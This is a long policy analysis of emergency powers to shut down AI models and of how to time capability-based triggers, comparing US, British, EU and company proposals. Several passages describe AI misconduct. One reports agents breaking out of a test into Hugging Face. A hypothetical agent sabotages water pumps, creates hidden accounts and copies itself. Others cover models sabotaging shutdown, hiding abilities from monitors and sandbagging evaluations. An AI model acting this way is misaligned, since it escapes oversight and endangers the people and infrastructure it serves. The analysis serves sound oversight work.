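According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late that evening, which puts the shutdown within seven hours of the order.

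The letter did not explain the danger. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The government may have known more than it told the company. It lifted the controls later in June.

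The order worked quickly because the legal power already existed and Anthropic controlled the only copies of the models in use. But nobody outside the government could tell what evidence had justified the order, or what would justify the next one.

### The choices in a standing power

A law written for AI emergencies could allow fast action while adding rules. A minister can act within hours but may have political motives, while a judge is more independent but needs time to hear evidence. Requiring proof that harm has already happened would make the law easy to apply, but officials may then act too late. An order against one model leaves a company's other products running. An order against a data centre also cuts off every hospital and shop that rents computers there, but it can work even if the model's owner has lost control of the model.

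The table compares four designs: the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026; a British amendment from May 2026; a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress; and the EU's AI Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill, not law | Proposal, not law | Company's draft, not law | In force |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | A cabinet minister | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | European Commission |
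| Evidence | A listed incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a computer system, with a catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a set size | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Target | A large company's model, or some users' access to it | A data centre, or AI running in it | A model | A general-purpose model offered in the EU |
| Length of order | No limit | No limit | 45 days at first | No limit |
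| Review | The secretary reconsiders, then a federal appeals court | Report to Parliament within seven days | The court hears the case before making an order | EU courts |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

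The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and records so that it could restore the model later and investigators could study what went wrong. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its being issued.

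Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. That is about fifteen times the average daily revenue of a company just above the threshold, but a company earning $30 billion a year from its model would lose about $82 million for each day it obeyed. For the largest developers, the stronger deterrent is therefore the clause that lets the attorney general take them to court.

The bill lists several kinds of incident. One is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Others involve no measured harm, such as when a model sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its abilities from a monitoring system. The secretary can therefore act before anyone dies, but only after the model has misbehaved. If a test showed that a well-behaved model could help terrorists design a virus, the secretary would have no power to stop it.

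The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, and the company could argue that it had not. The printed text is dated 13 July, ten days before the bill's introduction, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion without the break-in in mind. They could easily correct it by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

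### The British amendment

Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on the amendment with Sobel, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

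The amendment would only allow ministers to create the power through later regulations, so passing it would not itself create the power. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June, and by late August the bill had moved to the House of Lords. Amendments published by UK Parliament show that the bill has a separate power to give directions when national security is at risk, which might cover some of the same emergencies.

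Sobel's text is strongest on practical preparation. Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before reopening. The US bill calls for companies to keep a shutdown capability but does not require drills.

The amendment would also let the High Court award compensation, which the US bill does not mention. This right applies only when officials step in themselves, for example by closing the premises, because they believe an operator is breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed the minister's original order would have to rely on ordinary legal challenges, so the clause protects a suspected offender more explicitly than a company that cooperates.

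### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would require a court's approval before the government could suspend an AI model. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A single court in Washington could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The 37-page draft was unfinished, with several penalties and time limits still blank. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had proposed it (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*).

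The draft can stop a dangerous model before its first misuse, which the Kill Switch Act mostly cannot. In the policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) also recommended covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they earn little, which would include a well-funded start-up that has not yet sold anything.

Critics focused on the burden of proof. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. This objection seems slightly overstated, because a judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would already be aware of that harm. The lack of deference is a more serious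 problem. A judge with no technical training would have to choose quickly between two teams of experts, and the company would usually know more about its model than the government did.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the design, arguing that courts should be able to act fast, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but that the power to halt a model is large and needs a guard against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that officials should take a dangerous model down before arguing the case, because the harm from some AI accidents may be permanent.

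The comparison with workplace safety supports a faster procedure. Under US occupational safety law, a judge can halt work at a dangerous workplace for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. A similar clause for AI would let the government act overnight and give the company a hearing the same week.

The draft would also bar every other agency or official from suspending a model, Stanciuc reports, and Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risks. Cimino said that the power would not replace export controls or other national security powers, so the draft either needs an exception for them or does not match the company's intentions. He also promised to clarify that states could regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

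### Europe, California and China

The EU's power is the broadest of the four on paper. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". This is formally a "request", but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. EU law can also apply to smaller models than US bills usually do, and it covers dangers such as large-scale manipulation, as CSIS notes.

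This power may be too slow for an emergency, however. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. Officials can skip this step in urgent cases, but the act sets no timetable for doing so, and a regulator worried about losing in court might take weeks.

California's proposed shutdown power, which still needs a vote in the legislature, would apply to several leading developers because they are headquartered there. A federal law like Anthropic's draft could override it.

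China has more of its powers in place. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for, but it mainly divides up responsibilities and does not set criteria for stopping a model. Under separate rules in force since 2023, regulators can suspend a public generative AI service for violations that are serious or that the company refuses to correct. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the central government restrict network communications in a region during a major security incident. Officials can use these powers quickly, but a company is unlikely to get an independent court to overturn their decisions.

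### What American and British law already allows

The US Defense Production Act lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could plausibly make a cloud company provide computing power to people defending the electricity grid from an AI attack. Using the act to switch off a model would be much harder to justify, because Congress wrote it to make companies produce things. Most of the act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

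Export controls have proved the stronger tool. They are also hard to challenge in court, because the main statute exempts these decisions from the law normally used to sue federal agencies. The June order came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that Anthropic had good reason to think it could release Fable without permission. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes from the episode that Congress urgently needs to set the rules by law.

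Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is better suited to a shutdown. It lets the government make temporary regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament, subject to these tests:

- An event must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorist attack must threaten serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes cutting off energy, money or communications.
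- The emergency must have begun or be about to begin.
- The new rules must be necessary, and in proportion to the problem.
- The need must be urgent, because existing law would be too slow or might not work.

A senior minister can make the regulations alone if waiting for the monarch's approval would cause serious delay. They lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

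An AI system that was disabling power stations would probably meet these tests. But the act cannot make data centres install equipment or practise a shutdown before there is an emergency. A minister could have a valid order within hours and then find that nobody at the data centre knew which machines to turn off. This is the best argument for adding something like Sobel's amendment to a country's existing powers.

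### One emergency under two designs

Suppose an American company runs an AI agent that manages equipment for hundreds of water utilities. At 9am on a Monday, the agent starts changing pump settings against its instructions and creating hidden accounts for itself. The company is large enough for both the Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft to cover it. The times below are invented, except for the time the last step takes, which is close to what Anthropic needed in June.

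| Step | Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Company notices and calls officials | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Officials confirm that the agent is responsible | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Officials consult and write an order, or prepare a court case | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Court hears the case and rules | none | 18 hours |
| Company switches the agent off | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 22 hours | 60 hours |
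| Agent is off by | Tuesday, 7am | Wednesday, 9pm |

The court adds 38 hours, but preparation could remove most of them. If the government had template documents and experts ready to testify, and a trained judge were always on call, the court case might take six hours to prepare and four to hear. The total would fall to 28 hours.

The remaining delay is worth accepting if false alarms are common enough. Suppose a real failure does $20 million of damage an hour, a needless shutdown costs $200 million, and the court would refuse every needless shutdown. The minister's power is then better than waiting for the court if the chance that the alarm is real is above about 21% with a 38-hour delay, or about 63% with a six-hour delay. A government that shortens the delay by preparing its court case in advance can therefore justify requiring court approval even when an alarm is much more likely to be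 real.

What each proposal requires the government to show matters as much as how quickly it lets the government act. The secretary could act under the Kill Switch Act because the agent is disobeying instructions at critical infrastructure, which the bill counts as a loss of control. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would also have to show that the damage could exceed $1 billion or that more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. If damage so far were $200 million and nobody was ill, a cautious judge might refuse the government's request, and the agent would keep running even if the court ruled quickly.

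Late reporting could be worse than either. The Kill Switch Act gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident, which could push the total from 22 hours to more than 15 days. An emergency power needs a much shorter deadline, perhaps a few hours for a first warning.

### What no order can reach

The June order succeeded because users reached Fable through Anthropic's own service. If the company had published the model's parameters, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using them. The Kill Switch Act does not cover such people because it applies only to businesses that provide a model as a service and earn large sums from it. A criminal can also use a foreign service that is not bound by American orders.

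A smaller country also has the problem that its citizens mostly use models that run abroad. A British minister could close a data centre near London without affecting a model in Virginia. Britain could order internet companies to block the service, ask Washington for help or threaten the developer's British business, but each is slower or less certain than turning off the computers directly. An advance agreement between the two governments on how to pass on urgent shutdown requests would help Britain more than stronger shutdown powers at home.

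An order also does not undo what a model has already done. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, points out in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a rogue agent may already have broken into a network and left itself a way back in. In the water example, engineers would still have to find the hidden accounts and check every pump. If the agent had copied itself to computers elsewhere, they would have to find those too, and emergency powers over data centres might then be more useful than powers over the original company.

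### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's contracts shows how officials can use a security power in a way its drafters may not have expected. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. It refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

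The government had made parallel designations under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. On 26 March a federal court in California gave Anthropic a preliminary victory, the law firm Faegre Drinker reports. In August a court there found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to HSF Kramer. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk.

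The Pentagon had a serious argument, since an army that depends on a supplier's software has reason to worry if the supplier can change it or wants a say in how it is used. But the government's behaviour made the risk look less urgent. While it defended the designation in court, it was also working to give more agencies access to Anthropic's Mythos, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes.

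On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

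The designation removed Claude only from military work, so it was much milder than a shutdown. The main ruling still took more than six months. A company whose whole service was shut down for that long might go out of business before it could win its case.

### Would a new power make abuse more likely?

Opponents of a kill switch can cite the June order and the Pentagon dispute as evidence that officials will misuse whatever power they have. An official could win concessions on an unrelated contract just by privately threatening to switch off a company's main product, and there would be no order for a court to review.

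Supporters reply that the government can already do this, since the June order needed no AI law. Mowshowitz argues that a formal power open to quick challenge in court would be much better than the improvised one, which damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. Anthropic also objected to the June order but supported a government power to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair process.

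This reply works only if the new power replaces the old ones. If Congress passed the Kill Switch Act and left export controls unchanged, an official could avoid the Act's reporting and review rules by sending another export letter. Anthropic's draft would address this by making one route exclusive, but that route is slow. An exclusive route with a fast first order might be better, since companies would get the protection they want and officials could act before a full hearing.

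Vague legal tests make emergency powers easier to abuse. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may shut off what, and when. The Kill Switch Act names the official, but its definition of lost control includes a model that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that covers a shopping assistant that offers customers an unauthorised discount. A very precise list of dangerous behaviours, however, might miss the next one. Legislators could use the broad definition for mild steps, such as suspending a few accounts, and require evidence of grave danger before anyone shuts down a whole model.

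A shutdown can also hurt people who rely on the service. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some customers will eventually use such models to run hospitals or power grids. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules on shutdown equipment. But when the secretary issues an order, it has to be proportionate only to the incident, and the bill does not mention the harm the order itself might do. One added sentence could require the secretary to consider that harm. Customers also need a fallback, and the bill mentions the possibility of moving them to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

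Marlin warns that criminals might steal the off switch or fake a government order to use it. Companies can already turn off their own models, so the main new danger is the channel officials would use to give orders. Regular drills would help staff recognise a genuine order.

Emergency powers also tend to last. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than 45 years. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor any order under it would have an expiry date. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act offers a better model. The law could make an AI order lapse after seven days unless a court confirmed it, and could require the government to publish its reasons within that time, except for technical details that would help an attacker.

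Compensation is harder to design. Officials may hesitate in a real emergency if the government must always compensate the companies affected, but without any compensation they bear none of the cost of a false alarm. A legislature could require payment only when a court finds that officials lacked reasonable grounds. The government would then not have to pay for a reasonable mistake, but a company whose service was shut down over a political quarrel could claim compensation.

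## Setting triggers that fire in time

An official with emergency powers can have a model switched off within hours of deciding to act. But the decision may come months after the first evidence, and most other measures take much longer to carry out. Planners can work out how early the evidence has to appear by starting from the moment people need protection and subtracting the time needed to decide and act.

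### Counting backwards

A response has four steps. Someone has to detect a sign of danger, verify that it is real, decide to act, and implement the measure. So:

latest useful date for the sign = date of need − (detection + verification + decision + implementation)

Implementation is the lead time in the three-case rule, and the other steps use up part of the warning.

Suppose that in January 2029 criminals will become able to use AI models that break into hospital networks unaided, and a government wants hospitals to disconnect their medical equipment from the internet before then. Testers examine the best models every three months, so a model could have the skill that serves as the warning sign for up to three months before anyone notices. A second laboratory takes two months to repeat the test, ministers take one month to decide, and hospitals need nine months to do the work. The total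 is 15 months, so the warning sign has to appear by October 2027.

Nobody knows when the protections will be needed, but planners can choose a test score as the trigger that leaves 15 months to respond. Suppose hospitals are in danger once a model succeeds in 80% of simulated attacks, and the best score has been rising by four percentage points a month. At that rate, it will rise by 60 points during the response, so the trigger has to be a score of 20%. If officials set it at 80%, the hospitals would be protected 15 months late.

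If scores rise by six points a month, the trigger would have to be minus 10%, which is impossible, so the government must either start now or shorten the response. The response might take seven months if tests were monthly, the check took one month, the decision was made in advance and the equipment was already stockpiled. A trigger of 38% would then work.

Real scores rarely rise in a straight line. AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of AI hacking ability this year, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Assuming the fastest plausible progress and the slowest plausible response is safer, though it will produce more false alarms.

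### What fits into eight months

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, illustrate how fast a capability can grow. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. By mid-May a newer version had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

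On 1 December AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

Several conditions made the attack easier. The testers switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and no security team responded to alarms. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that a router error let the models reach protected internal systems directly and that the goal was narrow. But the network had no careless users or old, forgotten machines to exploit, and AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do. The test is strong evidence that the models can take over a well-built network once they have a foothold, but it did not measure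 whether they could do so with defenders watching.

Suppose a government had treated the April result as its sign and wanted protection in place by the time a model could beat a hardened network. If the government had taken three months to detect the result, verify it and decide what to do, it would have had five months left for implementation.

| Response | Implementation | Total | Ready in eight months? |
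|---|---|---|---|
| Order to switch off a model that its developer hosts | Under a day | 3 months | Yes |
| Several rounds of attacking and repairing a model's safeguards | 3 months | 6 months | Yes |
| Building a harder test network | 5 months | 8 months | Only just |
| Testing law with the bill and testers ready (hypothetical) | 6 months | 9 months | No |
| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, once enacted | 18 months | 21 months | No |
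| Replacing a hospital's old computers (hypothetical) | 24 months | 27 months | No |
| Testing law from a standing start (hypothetical) | 30 months | 33 months | No |

The prepared testing law would be one month late, so a government that could cut the first three steps from three months to two would have it working in time. Responses that take 18 months or more to implement would still be too late after any plausible saving on those steps.

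Eight months is also a generous estimate, because it is the time between AISI's two announcements and the models were closer together. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Mathrubhumi reports. If the interval was five months, only the shutdown order would have been in time.

The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, and models beat it the first time AISI used it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Testers therefore need to start building the next range before models pass the current one.

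### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Speed | Reliability | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test at the danger level | Late, because the capability already exists | Good if the model passes, weaker if it fails | A developer can test half-heartedly, and a model can underperform |
| Early-warning sign below the danger level | Early | More false alarms | The same, and critics can easily argue that the danger is still distant |
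| Real incident | Usually last | The harm is certain but its cause may not be | Companies can report late, and attackers can hide their use of AI |
| Calendar date | Known in advance | Unrelated to what models can do | Nobody can fake it, but legislators can postpone it |

A test's reliability depends on how closely it resembles the real danger. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice in making a biological or chemical weapon. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they succeeded more often than a control group, but it would be too dangerous to run. Testers could instead set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, but these are expensive and slow, so testers mostly rely on quick sets of questions. Answering these is much easier than making a weapon. A model that does badly on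 them is probably not a useful weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be.

Quick tests are therefore better as early-warning signs than as proof. The primer recommends leaving a buffer by making safeguards compulsory once tests suggest a model is near the danger level. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed a similar system in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes its "yellow lines", which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on development or release.

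Early warnings can also come from ordinary work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI completes weeks-long software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. These signs would be harder for a company to hide from its own staff than a test score, but outsiders would still depend on the company to report them.

Triggers based on incidents fire late. On 3 November 2026 experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in software flaws that AI was helping to find (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A government waiting for confirmed attacks would have acted more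 than seven months after AISI's April result, and up to twelve weeks after the attacks began to increase. The centre said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, so the rise does not show that criminals had the skills AISI measured.

Near misses can provide earlier triggers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials. Reporting deadlines further shorten the delay before authorities learn of a problem, but only if the company has noticed it. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, while New York's RAISE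 Act gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

A calendar date is most useful when a measure takes so long that no warning sign is likely to come early enough. The government in the hospital example could order the work to be finished by January 2029, or within seven months of a model scoring 38%, whichever comes first. The fixed date protects the hospitals if the warning sign is missed, at the risk of disconnecting the equipment sooner than necessary.

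### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger puts a measure into effect as soon as the stated condition is met. A discretionary trigger requires an official to decide whether to act. Most proposed emergency powers are discretionary, and their use is subject to their own legal tests.

In the hospital example, an automatic trigger would save the month that ministers need and spare them from deciding while a company with a product to launch is lobbying them. But it would act on a test result even if the test was flawed. An official who learned about the router error in Zero Energy could ask AISI to run the test again, whereas an automatic rule would have gone ahead. However, an official who has discretion and is afraid of being wrong can delay the decision by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

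A government can combine automatic triggers with ministerial judgment by reversing the default. For example, a measure could take effect 14 days after a model reaches the trigger score on a test, unless a minister publishes reasons for stopping it. The minister can still correct an obvious error, but inaction no longer delays the measure. This works best for measures that are easy to undo, such as extra monitoring or limits on who may use a model. Closing a service that hospitals depend on is too serious to be triggered by a test score alone.

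### If-then commitments and the case of Claude Opus 4

AI companies began adopting if-then commitments in 2023. The Carnegie primer describes a version in which companies promise to delay release or development if the required safeguards are not ready. People who think the danger is close and people who think it is decades away can both agree to this. If the danger does turn out to be decades away, the company will have paid for little more than testing.

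Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By mid-2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks, and 16 companies had promised to write one. That December, Karnofsky (2024), who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, proposed six capabilities that might deserve them in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. If-then commitments also help companies plan, and *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes them as a roadmap for keeping security in step with AI progress. California's SB 53 has since put parts of the idea into law.

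Anthropic's commitment was triggered in May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These were stricter safeguards to prevent the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to prevent its theft. Automatic filters checked users' questions and the model's answers. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters, including a requirement that two people approve access and a limit on how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. Copying such a large file at that speed would take a long time, giving the company a chance to notice the theft.

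Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy required them if a model reached the threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. Uncertainty could therefore fire the trigger before the company had finished verifying the danger. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that work on the protections began while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not require them.

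If the alarm was false, it did fairly little harm. The filters needed moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model didn't need them. The case is good evidence that a company can prepare safeguards early and switch them on before it is sure they are needed. It is much weaker evidence that a company would stop a release, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model.

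The activation also had critics. A forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing an earlier promise. One reader wondered whether treating Opus 4 only "as if" it had crossed the threshold meant Anthropic had technically kept its word.

### How the companies rewrote their promises

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if the rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only if the rating was high or below. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to two. A "high" rating means that a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "critical" rating means that it could open up new ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk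 if a rival had already released a similar one.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what to do about a critical model. It had to do so sixteen months later, in August 2026, when Astra was possibly at that level for hacking. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

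On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a critical rating. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The trigger led the company to delay public access and strengthen its safeguards. But OpenAI was still deciding on the consequences after the model had apparently reached the threshold, when the company had the strongest commercial reason to choose mild ones. The release does not prove that OpenAI broke its original rule, because the 2023 ratings took safeguards into account, while the new one describes what the model can do without them.

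Anthropic changed its policy more openly. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise in Version 3.0, published in February. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy had tied each capability level to specific safeguards. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives more space to a safety roadmap, industry-wide recommendations, and risk reports with outside review.

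Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. A government should therefore treat a voluntary commitment as useful evidence of what a company plans to do, not as a guarantee that it will stop.

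### How triggers fail

People who would lose from a measure have a strong reason to dispute the evidence for it. With Zero Energy, they could point to the missing defenders, the router error and the disabled safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action altogether, as they have in climate negotiations. Developers' published thresholds also differ, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. It would help to agree before the test on which conditions count, how many successes are enough and who will repeat the test. Testing agreements are a natural place to record these terms.

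Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 OpenAI listed this among the risks for which it was still developing tests. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that can identify tests and seems helpful, but whose evaluators admit they could not tell if it was lying. Because sandbagging can only hide a skill, Astra's success on Zero Energy remains convincing, but a failure by a model that had recognised the test would be much less reassuring. Testers can also overestimate the ability of a model that has memorised similar problems, so they have to keep their questions off the public internet.

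Companies and governments can move a threshold as models approach it. Sometimes they should, because a threshold written years earlier may describe the wrong danger. To allow corrections but discourage changes made for convenience, a rule could limit any loosening to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. SB 53 requires developers to explain material changes, but it does not stop them from making changes just before a release.

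A trigger can also fail because nobody has the job of declaring that it has fired. In the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, worried employees do not know whom in government to contact. Testers may think their job is only to report scores, while ministers wait for the testers to tell them the situation is serious. A plan should name one official who must declare within a fixed number of days whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a deputy to do so if that official is away. Wasil and colleagues recommend a staffed hotline and regular drills. The drills would show whether people know their roles.

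### Short timelines and false alarms

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to include short timelines in their planning, and observe that plans for harder scenarios often work well in easier ones. Whether a security measure should be ready by the earliest plausible date depends on the downsides of having it early or late.

Suppose that each month the hospitals spend disconnected before the danger arrives costs $20 million in inconvenience, and that each month they spend exposed after it arrives costs $200 million in damage. The average cost is lowest if the government accepts a chance of being late of:

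cost of a month early ÷ (cost of a month early + cost of a month late) = 20 ÷ 220, or about 9%

The government should therefore have the hospitals ready by the date that it thinks has a 9% chance of being too late. If being too early were as bad as being too late, it should plan for the median date instead. These dates can be years apart. In Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, expert-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving before some point in 2027, and the median was 2030. The advice to plan on short timelines is right for most security measures, since a successful attack is usually far worse than a few months of unnecessary caution, but it is wrong for a measure when having it in place early is as bad as the harm it prevents.

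False alarms are harder to tolerate when they repeat, and after a few, officials may stop responding. Suppose testers examine 30 models a year, one of them dangerous, using a test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the test will flag about 2.9 safe models and 0.9 dangerous ones a year, so roughly three in four alarms will be false.

If a second, independent test with the same error rates has to confirm each alarm, only about one confirmed alarm in four will be false. But both tests will flag just 81% of dangerous models, and the second one takes time. The government can avoid much of this trade-off by responding in stages. The first alarm could start extra monitoring and bring the hospitals' equipment out of storage, while the order to disconnect waits for the second test. If the second test takes two months and preparation can go on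 in the meantime, waiting for confirmation adds almost no time to the response.

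## Measures that lose their value once a capability spreads

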